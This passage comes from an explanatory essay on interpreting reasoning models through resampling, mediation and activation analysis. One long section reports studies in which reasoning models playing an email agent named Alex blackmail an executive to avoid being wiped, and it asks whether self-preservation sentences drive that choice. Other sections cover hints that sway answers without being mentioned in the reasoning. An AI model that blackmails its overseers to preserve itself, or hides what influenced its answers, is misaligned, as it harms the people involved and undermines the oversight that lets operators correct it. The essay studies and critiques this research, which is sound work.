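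Suppose the year in the monarch example is a whole sentence, and in one run the model wrote "The year is 2024." With that sentence, the probabilities of Charles and Elizabeth are 0.95 and 0.05. If the model starts again just before it, they are 0.61 and 0.39, which gives a resampling importance of 0.53. But 60 percent of those rollouts contain 2024 again. Among the rollouts that contain 2021 instead, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90, which gives a counterfactual importance of 2.38.

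Counterfactual importance measures what difference the content of the sentence makes, even if the model was almost certain to write it, while resampling importance measures what difference it makes to keep this sentence rather than sample it again. If the model had written 2024 with probability 0.99, the counterfactual importance would still be 2.38, but the resampling importance would be close to zero because the model would almost always write 2024 again. Near-certain tokens can't be forks for the same reason.

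Planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including "Wait" and other signs of backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ten problems. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

The clearest example is a question about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first settled on 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Over the next few sentences, the share of rollouts with the right answer fell. Then the model wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666 in decimal", and the share rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately didn't reveal this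 rise, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion that would correct its mistake.

The method's weak point is how it decides whether two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues compare the sentences' embeddings and count them as different if their similarity is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different. "The year is 2024" and "The year is 2021" would very likely score above 0.8, and the filter would then discard replacements that change the answer.

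Using only replacements that differ in meaning leaves some estimates with very little data. When the model resamples a calculation, it usually writes nearly the same calculation again. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable with fewer than ten such replacements, which is more likely to happen for calculations than for plans. The ranking of sentence types is therefore less certain at the bottom than at the top.

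Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues do this by comparing how often a sentence like the later one appears with and without the earlier one. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number 488 pages. It missed one 4 and got 89 instead of 90. It then wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference". The probability that it would go through its steps again was 0.32 higher with this sentence than without it. The model did check its work, but its final answer was still wrong, so a sentence can strongly influence the reasoning without improving the answer.

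### Evidence from inside the network

Bogdan and colleagues also looked for influential sentences by examining the network's attention, the mechanism that lets it use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Attention consists of many units called heads, each with its own weights on the earlier text.

For each attention head, the researchers averaged the attention that every sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly, while others, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. The same heads tended to do this on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problem set. Receiver heads mostly attended to plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks, and very little to calculations.

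This broadly agrees with the resampling results, but the link is weak. The correlation between the attention a sentence received from these heads and its measured effect on later sentences averaged only 0.22. The heads do contribute somewhat to performance. The intact model had 64 percent accuracy on a set of problems. Accuracy fell to 28 percent when the researchers disabled 512 receiver heads out of the model's 1,920 heads, and to 37 percent when they disabled 512 heads that were mostly other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

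Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not whether that information matters. To test this causally, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed in each later sentence. This method captures only the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. The results of the two methods had an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart.

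Correlations this low are hard to interpret. The methods measure somewhat different things, and the resampling estimates are noisy, so the two wouldn't agree perfectly even if both were good. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The positive correlations in 19 of the 20 responses are evidence that both methods detect something real, but not that either one ranks individual sentences accurately.

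### Steps that come back

Deleting a sentence may have little effect simply because the model writes the same thing a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, meaning how many times they have to intervene before its content stays away:

1. Cut the text at the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original.
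3. If the similarity is above a threshold, cut the text at that sentence, let the model continue from there, and add one to the count.
4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or when the count reaches a set limit.

A stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, is calculated like counterfactual importance but uses only rollouts in which the content never returns after the original sentence's position. In principle, this is a better measure of what the content contributes. If a model always restates its plan after losing it, ordinary counterfactual importance will be near zero even if the model couldn't reach the outcome without the plan.

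The stricter measure has a drawback because it selects rollouts by something that happens later. Suppose that after a plan to blackmail someone is removed, the model is equally likely to go in either of two directions. In the first, it returns to the plan 90 percent of the time. In the second, more harmless direction, it returns 10 percent of the time. If we keep only the rollouts in which the plan never returns, nine tenths of them will come from the second direction, even though the model takes it only half the time. The measure then greatly overstates how much more harmless the model becomes when the plan is removed.

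In the extreme case, the result is true almost by definition. Suppose a model always writes "So the answer is Charles" just before it answers Charles. The runs that never contain this sentence are the ones that answer Elizabeth, so the sentence gets a very high score although it only reports a decision. Replacing the content each time it returns, without selecting runs afterwards, would keep the runs heading towards Charles and towards Elizabeth in their original proportions. Macar and colleagues intervene repeatedly, but they also define the measure by whether the content stayed absent, so it's unclear how much of this distortion remains.

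### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had designed to test whether models would harm their operators. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session starts, and that Kyle Johnson, the only person who can stop the wipe, is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

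The study used four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, a Llama model modified by Nvidia, and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences by function, such as planning, finding leverage over Kyle, and self-preservation.

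Chains of thought that lead to blackmail often contain self-preservation sentences such as "My primary goal is survival". These sentences had little measured effect on blackmail, although they read like the motive. They were the easiest to remove, and their content disappeared after about one to four interventions in all four models. They scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter importance measure, lower than planning sentences. Inserting self-preservation sentences into the reasoning also barely changed the blackmail rate.

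For a response that the model gives about half the time, a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of only two to four percentage points in its probability. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are more like rationalizations than causes, and that blackmail comes from noticing the leverage and planning how to use it.

One detail of the labelling supports them. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to label a plan as self-preservation if it emphasized survival. Including such plans should have made the self-preservation category look more important, yet it still scored lowest.

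Even so, the study doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive for the blackmail. When the researchers remove a sentence about survival from the reasoning, the prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals. If those are enough to make the model resist being wiped, restating the motive will have little effect. A better test would change the prompt so that Alex was in no danger and compare how often the model used blackmail.

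Earlier sentences can hide a sentence's effect in the same way. The stricter measure excludes rollouts in which the removed content returns later, but it doesn't account for earlier sentences that already contain it. For example, if the fifth sentence says that survival is the goal and the researchers remove a similar sentence at position 30, the fifth sentence remains in the context. The cleanest test would use only the first self-preservation sentence in each chain of thought.

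Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is null and that a model's internal computation may not match its text. Their claim that the sentences themselves had little effect is well supported. They also suggest that this is evidence against self-preservation as a motive, but that depends on how far the model needed to write the motive down for it to have an effect.

### What a hundred rollouts can show

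The blackmail study selected only chains of thought that ended in blackmail. This doesn't bias the measured effect of any one sentence, because the new rollouts can end in any way, but it does affect which sentences are studied. A remark about ethics that turned the model away from blackmail would appear only in the chains that were left out. The study can therefore identify what keeps a chain of thought continuing toward blackmail, but it can't show what distinguishes that chain from one that ends with Alex accepting the shutdown. *Thought Anchors* had a better design in this respect, since it used one correct and one incorrect response to each problem.

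Random error also limits what the study can establish about single sentences. The standard error of a rate p estimated from n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.05 for a rate of one half and 100 rollouts. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.07, so an effect on the blackmail rate has to be about 14 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. To detect a three-point effect, the researchers would need more than 2,000 rollouts with the sentence and as many without it.

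An outcome such as blackmail may still be fairly common even if it never appears in 100 rollouts. If its true probability is 3 percent, there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Seeing none in 100 therefore rules out rates well above 3 percent, but not a rate of 1 or 2 percent, which would still produce many cases of blackmail in a model with many users.

Zero counts can also make the estimated KL divergence infinite. If 100 rollouts with a sentence all end in blackmail, and one rollout without it ends in acceptance, the formula divides by zero. Researchers often avoid this by adding a small number to every count. Macar and colleagues must have handled such cases, but neither their paper nor its appendices describe how.

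A further problem is that estimates of KL divergence from small samples are too high on average. Two sets of 100 rollouts from exactly the same distribution will almost never have identical rates, and any difference gives a positive divergence. When there is no real effect, the average estimate is approximately

(K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

where K is the number of possible outcomes, and n and m are the numbers of rollouts in the two sets. With 100 rollouts in each set, this is 0.01 for two outcomes and 0.05 for six, provided none of the outcomes is very rare. Averaging over many sentences doesn't remove the bias, because positive errors can't cancel each other out. The paper and its appendices describe no correction for this either.

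The values reported for self-preservation, 0.001 to 0.003, are lower than this formula gives even when there is no effect. The outcome may have been almost certain by the time these sentences appeared, so that the model blackmailed Kyle in nearly all rollouts with or without them. In that case, the low scores show mainly that the sentences came too late to matter. Alternatively, an adjustment for zero counts may have made the two distributions look more alike, or the researchers may have combined rollouts from many sentences before comparing them.

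The upward bias is a reason to doubt the comparison with planning sentences, but not the finding that self-preservation sentences had a small effect, since upward bias alone can't make a large effect look small. The bias is greater when fewer rollouts lack the content, and content that resists removal may be absent from only a few. With two outcomes, no real effect and 100 rollouts in the comparison set, the formula gives about 0.055 if the content stays absent in 10 rollouts and 0.011 if it stays absent in 90. Planning sentences could therefore score five times as high as self-preservation sentences even if their effects were the same.

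Researchers could check this by randomly reassigning the rollouts to the two sets and recalculating the divergence many times. The average would be the score to expect by chance. When an outcome has only two values, they could also avoid the problem by using the signed difference between the two rates, whose errors do cancel out over many sentences. Macar and colleagues used the signed difference for the résumé decisions.

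Another reason for caution is that the researchers developed the stricter measure after ordinary counterfactual importance had given fairly similar scores to all kinds of sentence. The stricter measure may well be better, since models do restate removed content. But the contrast between planning and self-preservation would be more convincing if the researchers had fixed the measure first and then tested it on new scenarios.

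### Whether sampling explains anything

Even a perfect estimate of a sentence's effect would not explain why the network responds to the sentence as it does. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, has turned this kind of concern into a precise standard. Its *Competing with sampling* argues that sampling can reveal that there is a reason for a model's average behaviour without showing what that reason is. The organization wants to replace sampling with mechanistic estimates, which deduce the average from the structure of the network.

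Suppose a network returns 1 on each of 100 randomly chosen inputs. Sampling would give the estimate that it returns 1 on nearly all inputs. A mechanistic estimator with no information about the network's structure can't generalize from those 100 inputs. It can estimate a high average only if it has an explanation of why the network returns 1.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. If the time allows 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. For 100 runs and an outcome with probability one half, the typical error would be at most 0.05, which is the typical error from 100 rollouts.

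An explanation could succeed trivially by containing the answer. To prevent this, the principle requires the same explanation to work, on average, across many contexts. For text generation, we can treat the prompt as the context and the random draws as the input. An adequate explanation would then have to predict the outcome distribution for many prompts, not just for one question about the monarch.

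The monarch example shows that knowing the structure can save work. Someone who knows that only the year and the name matter can calculate the exact rate for Elizabeth, 0.39, from the probabilities in three forward passes: one before the year, one after 2024 and one after 2021. Estimating that rate to within about one percentage point by sampling takes around 2,400 runs. A full mechanistic estimate would also derive the probabilities 0.6 and 0.05 from the weights.

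Nobody can do this for a language model yet. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks, and the largest one its researchers believed they more or less understood had 32 parameters. They put substantial work into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number in a list, but they could not match the accuracy of sampling.

Mechanistic estimates have since beaten sampling on some larger networks, but only before training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that tracks statistics of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method relies on the weights being random, and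 training makes them far from random.

Researchers who use resampling can therefore reply that they have no working alternative. A better reply is that they are running an experiment, not just estimating an average. They change one sentence, hold the earlier text fixed, and compare the results. This can show that a decision to convert to decimal leads a model to the right answer, just as a clinical trial can show that penicillin cures an infection before anyone knows how. On Railton's account, the resampling result leaves out the mechanism, but it identifies a cause that someone could act on.

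They can also point out that a mechanistic explanation may not help a human reader. The Alignment Research Center expects that its explanations will be written in a formal language and may be as incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm could use such an explanation to calculate how often a model blackmails people, but someone who asked why the model did so might learn more from knowing which sentence in its reasoning made the difference.

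Neither reply helps with rare outcomes. In one of the organization's examples, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case. Someone who knew about this structure could estimate each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. A hundred rollouts per sentence can help explain behaviour a model shows fairly often, but they provide almost no information about which sentence would make a one-in-a-million failure more likely.

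## How a model's own earlier words shape what follows

Once the decoder adds a token to the prefix, the network processes it like any other text there. The prefix doesn't record that the token had a probability of only, say, 0.4, or that another random number would have led to a different token.

Earlier words are normally good evidence about later ones. A person who dates a letter 2021 usually knows what year it is, so a model trained on human writing learns to continue such a letter with the facts of 2021. When the model samples "2021" itself, the year comes from a random draw and carries no new information about the date, but the network still raises the probability of Elizabeth from 0.39 to 0.90. Researchers call the underlying mismatch exposure bias. During training, a model mostly continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

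The model may then build on a mistake or correct it. Suppose that after writing 2021, it changes the year to 2024 with probability c before naming anyone. The probability of Elizabeth after 2021 is then 0.90 − 0.85c. If c is 0, the model always keeps 2021 and the probability is 0.90. If c is 1, the probability is 0.05, the same as after 2024, so the year it first drew does not affect the answer.

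### Building on a mistake

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of commitment. It put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95 percent of the time, the models' first word was yes or no, before any working. These questions probably need more steps than a network can carry out in one forward pass, and the first word was often wrong. ChatGPT got 60 percent of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83 percent wrong.

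The models then justified their wrong answers with further false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. On average, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims when given them in isolation, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model makes them to stay consistent with an earlier error.

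Those percentages may somewhat overstate how often the models recognize their mistakes. The correct answer to a question such as "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" was no, so a model that tends to say no would seem to recognize its mistakes. Asking the same kind of question about true claims would show how much any such tendency inflates the percentages.

It's also not quite certain that the first word caused the false claims, because nobody replaced it and let the model continue. In the closest test, the models were told to think step by step before answering, and average error fell to 9 percent for ChatGPT and 4 percent for GPT-4. Avoiding an early commitment would explain the drop, but so would the extra forward passes in which the models could work out the answer.

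Sampling barely changed GPT-4's error rate, which was 83 percent under greedy decoding and 82 percent at a temperature of 0.9. If the wrong first word had typically had a probability of about 0.6, sampling would have produced many more right answers, so the wrong word was probably close to certain on most questions. A word can commit a model to a false explanation without being a forking token, because the model would have written it in almost every sample.

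*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47 percent of the instruction-tuned versions' false answers, the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 at the step where the answer began. The share rose with model size. Sometimes the model did not produce the correct concept because its probability was split among several ways of writing it. In these cases, another likely token could have started the right answer.

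### Errors in a longer record

An early error can also make unrelated later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

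The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. When the answers contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at that turn, so length alone doesn't explain their decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

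Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks, or because the system removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

Reasoning doesn't always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two wrong solutions into the prompts of 11 reasoning models and told the models to check them before solving the problem. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 to 17.5 percent on ten problems from AIME 2024, while GPT-5 lost less than a point on the same problems. Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong.

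The wrong solutions also affected the structure of the new ones. In the Game of 24, a player must use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. Cheng and colleagues represented each attempt as a tree of operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Attempts written after a wrong solution resembled it more closely than fresh attempts did.

The difference between these two studies probably comes from the tasks. A reasoning model can redo a few additions without consulting its earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that strong models sometimes fail, and the wrong solutions were harder to dismiss because strong models had written them. Most of these solutions were in the prompt, not in the model's own output. But GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also declined when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas taking the most common answer from independent attempts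 improved accuracy.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations about GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. When seven open-weight models gave a wrong answer, they repeated a mistake already in the conversation more than 75 percent of the time. If the conversation contained one wrong answer, choosing at random among the three wrong options would repeat it only a third of the time. The models' entropy also fell after an answer appeared in the conversation, whether or not it was correct. Low entropy late in a generation is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right, because the model may be repeating something.

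### Noticing a wrong or odd step

Models also often recover from bad steps. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted correct chains of thought from nine reasoning models at five points. They made seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the opening of a chain of thought on another subject. Each model then continued each of its own altered chains eight times. In most conditions, nearly all altered chains led to the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations.

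In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number for which putting a 5 in front gives 12 less than nine times the number. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model's next words were "Wait, no, that's not quite right." When they inserted reasoning about bias in machine learning, the model followed it briefly, said it had gone off track, and returned to the problem.

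Another model classified the sentences after each change by whether they expressed doubt. About 15 percent of sentences do so in unaltered reasoning. The share jumped immediately after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. However, recovering from an inserted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53 to 665 percent, depending on the model.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When a language model rewrote the chain so far in a more assertive style, the share of sentences expressing doubt in the continuation fell to about 8 percent. Seven of the nine models reasoned more briefly, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models to recover. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because paraphrasing altered the whole chain so far rather than just one step, as the other changes did.

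They also tested the effect of doubt directly by adding "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points when the change was an unrelated opening early in the chain. The gain was less than one point when the change was a wrong step, though recovery was already so common in that case that there was little room for improvement.

These results are weaker evidence about the errors models make on their own, because the researchers used only problems that all the models had solved, and another model or a program wrote the altered text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when someone else presents them. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5 percent. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made the models more likely to correct it.

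A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to correct than inserted ones. If it uses a false formula because the network gives that formula a high probability, it is unlikely to doubt the formula much when it rereads it. A paragraph about the American Civil War inserted in the middle of an algebra problem is easy to recognize as out of place. High recovery rates after inserted errors therefore don't show that a model would recover from its own errors.

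### Sentences the model would not have written

This difference matters when someone edits a chain of thought to find out what caused an answer. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point, and off-policy otherwise. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions.) In the monarch example, changing 2024 to 2021 is on-policy, because the model writes 2021 in 40 percent of runs. Changing it to 1875 is off-policy. The model might then answer Victoria or say that the year is wrong, but neither response helps explain why 39 percent of its runs answer Elizabeth.

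Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy edits in their blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage the model from exposing private information, for instance by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. They wrote some off-policy sentences by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from a different chain of thought by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and kept the continuations whose next sentence had the intended meaning.

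The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the model ended in blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers edited the five most influential positions in a chain or positions chosen at random.

They also examined what the model did right after each insertion. "No effect" means the model carried on as before, "acknowledged" means it referred to the new sentence but kept its approach, and "plan shift" means it substantially changed its approach.

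| Source of the sentence | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at that point | 67.4% | 87.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
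| Same model, other chain | 62.0% | 77.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 27.6% | 17.8% |

In a conference presentation, Macar and colleagues say that off-policy edits have a weak effect because unfamiliar text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. The table supports this only in part. The model did ignore off-policy sentences more often, but in the blackmail scenario they still changed its immediate plan in 62 to 65 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for on-policy sentences. This small gap can't by itself explain why on-policy edits changed the final outcome and off-policy edits hardly did.

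One reason may be that the model's new plan isn't always better than its old one. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model dropped an idea about Kyle's passcode and considered reporting his affair to get him removed. Shifts toward and away from blackmail could cancel out in the final blackmail rate. The model may also have returned to its old plan later.

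On-policy sentences might work better for reasons other than familiarity. One on-policy sentence, "However, that's speculative", followed a far-fetched idea about how Jessica could interfere, while many of the off-policy sentences were as general as "But I'm not sure". The on-policy sentence may have been more relevant. The researchers also had an AI agent use token probabilities to compose likely sentences, but these were less effective than resampled ones. This suggests that making a sentence probable isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether familiarity or relevance explains the difference.

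On-policy edits are also hard to test at points where the model is very likely to continue toward blackmail. If none of its sampled sentences expresses doubt, there is no on-policy expression of doubt to insert. Leaving out these points would limit the test mainly to places where the outcome was still uncertain, which would make the edits' effects look larger than they are across the whole chain.

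The pattern also partly reversed in mathematics. On problems from the MATH dataset, the model ignored 32 percent of the on-policy sentences but only 9 percent of the handwritten ones, and the handwritten ones changed its approach more often. So off-policy edits don't always have weaker local effects. A better reason to prefer on-policy edits is that they compare text the model might have written. An off-policy edit is the right test of how an agent handles text from a faulty tool or an attacker.

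### Direct effects and effects carried by the text

A prompt can influence an answer directly, because it remains in the prefix, and indirectly, through the text the model writes before the answer. We can separate these effects by treating the intermediate text as a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts.

Let P₁ be the probabilities with a hint in the prompt and P₀ the probabilities without it. Let m be the text written up to some point and y the final answer. The overall probability of y with the hint is Σₘ P₁(m) P₁(y | m), and the same formula with P₀ gives the probability without it. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting Σₘ P₁(m) P₀(y | m), gives

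P₁(y) − P₀(y) = Σₘ P₁(m) [P₁(y | m) − P₀(y | m)] + Σₘ [P₁(m) − P₀(m)] P₀(y | m)

The first sum is the direct effect, which keeps the text the same and changes only whether the hint is in the prompt. The second is the text-mediated effect, which leaves the hint out of the prompt but uses the kinds of text the model writes when the hint is there.

Suppose a hint raises the probability that the model writes 2021 from 0.4 to 0.7 and has no other effect. The probability of Elizabeth then rises from 0.39 to 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. The direct effect is zero because the probability of each name given the year is unchanged. The text-mediated effect is therefore the whole increase, 0.3 × 0.90 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.255.

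Suppose that in one run the model was given the hint, wrote 2024 and then answered Elizabeth. After 2024, the probability of Elizabeth is 0.05 with or without the hint, so the hint did not affect the choice of name at that point. It also halved the probability of the complete text, from 0.03 to 0.015. The hint makes Elizabeth a more likely answer overall, but it does not explain why the model gave that answer in this run.

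A hinted run that wrote 2021 might have done so even without the hint. By the bounds for fixed-noise counterfactuals, between 43 and 86 percent of such runs would have written 2024 without the hint, depending on the sampler.

The split isn't always unique. Suppose the hint also raised the probability of Elizabeth from 0.90 to 0.95 after 2021 and from 0.05 to 0.15 after 2024. The total effect would be 0.32. The formula divides this into 0.065 direct and 0.255 text-mediated. An equally valid version, which measures the direct effect on texts written without the hint, gives 0.08 direct and 0.24 text-mediated. The split also depends on where the intermediate text ends. If it ends before the year, none of the effect passes through the text, so all of it counts as direct.

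Language models are unusually well suited to this analysis. Their next-token probabilities depend only on the prefix, so a researcher can pair any prompt with any intermediate text and run the model on the result. In studies of people, by contrast, some unmeasured factor may influence both the mediator and the outcome, and researchers often can't rule it out.

### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

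Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model MMLU questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

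They then tested how much of the hint's influence the text carried:

1. Cut the chain of thought after its first sentence.
2. Put this text after the same question with the hint removed.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and record how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The transplanted text therefore made the hinted answer more likely even after the hint was gone. The model also didn't immediately reject the transplanted reasoning, which suggests that this reasoning was close to something the model might have written without the hint.

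Some of this rise was inevitable, because all 40 chains ended in the hinted answer and the share therefore had to approach 100 percent near the end. The same would happen with a chain that reached that wrong answer without a hint, so transplanting such chains for comparison would show how much of the early rise came from the hint. The gradual shape of the rise is more informative, since a single bad step could also have produced the wrong answer. These chains also cannot show what share of the hint's average effect comes through the text, because the formula averages over all the texts written with the hint, including those that reached other answers.

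Across all the chains of thought the researchers collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained the hint. This fits the finding that paraphrasing reduced both doubt and accuracy. A hint may work partly by making the model less likely to question a step that favours the hinted answer, though a difference in word counts doesn't establish this.

Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly changes many of the model's choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, and the changes add up. They distinguish this from settling on the hinted answer and then inventing a justification. A person looking for a false sentence in such a chain may not find one.

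Their résumé study gives a rough estimate of how much of an effect can pass through the text a model writes. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in names that suggested ethnicity and gender. In the comparison of Black women with White men, differences in the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5 percent of the effect on decisions, averaged over eight résumés. This figure comes from a regression on ordinary outputs, without transplants or resampling, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

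### Tracing a late word to its cause

GPT-4 wrote "13" as part of a false factorization to support its claim that 9677 isn't prime. A full account of the forward pass at that step would explain why the model wrote 13 rather than, say, 7, given a prefix in which it had already denied that the number was prime. To explain why it gave a factorization at all, we have to go back to the first word of its answer.

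The same applies to Elizabeth after 2021, where the draw of the year mattered most. Resampling from successively earlier points can locate such a draw, or show that no single draw mattered most, as with the hinted questions, where the cause was spread over many sentences.

Removing an error from a transcript may create a situation that the model would never have been in. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that fill in plans using software tools. The researchers stopped 319 runs after an agent had stored a wrong value, changed the record of what had happened, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

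After a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, the models got 66 percent of the next items right, compared with 51 percent after a note of equal length with no useful content. With a record rewritten so that the agent appeared to have stored the correct value, they got 44 percent right, compared with 50 percent with the unedited record. Both the corrective note and the rewritten record showed the correct value. The models may have done worse with the rewritten record because it showed the correction as already done, so they did not make it themselves. Many runs also reached the 24-step limit, especially with the rewritten record, which may explain part of the difference.

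Removing the error from the transcript left the wrong value in storage, so the edit made the record false. The drop in performance that followed therefore doesn't show that the error had been helping. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the record and the stored data separately. When a database change was missing, the model completed 45 percent of tasks after a message that the change had failed, and 28 percent after a message that it had succeeded. When the change was present, the rates were 38 percent after the failure message and 49 percent after the success message.

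## What the analysis of a single forward pass explains

Resampling measures a language model's probabilities but doesn't show how the network computes them. Researchers study that computation by looking at the numbers inside a forward pass.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, at every token position and updates it layer by layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within a position. Each hidden state therefore depends only on the text up to its own position. After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the hidden state at the final position.

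### Which number the analysis accounts for

Most analyses of a forward pass explain a single number, usually the logit of one token or the difference between the logits of two. At a temperature of 1, the difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities:

zᵢ − zⱼ = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ)

In the monarch example, the difference between the two years' logits is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A single logit is less informative, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A component that raises the logits of 2024 and 2021 by the same amount helps explain why the model writes one of these years rather than some other word, but not why 2024 is one and a half times as likely as 2021.

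Even the difference between the logits of 2024 and 2021 doesn't capture the whole next-token distribution. If the network also gave 2023 a probability of 0.2, reducing the probabilities of 2024 and 2021 to 0.48 and 0.32, the difference would still be 0.41, so an explanation of it would miss the change.

An explanation of the logits still holds when a user changes the temperature or top-p, because the decoder applies them afterwards.

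### Activation patching and circuits

Activation patching finds out which hidden states carry a piece of information by copying them from one run into another:

1. Choose two prefixes that differ in one respect, such as the monarch question followed by 2024 and the same question followed by 2021.
2. Run the network on the first prefix and record its activations.
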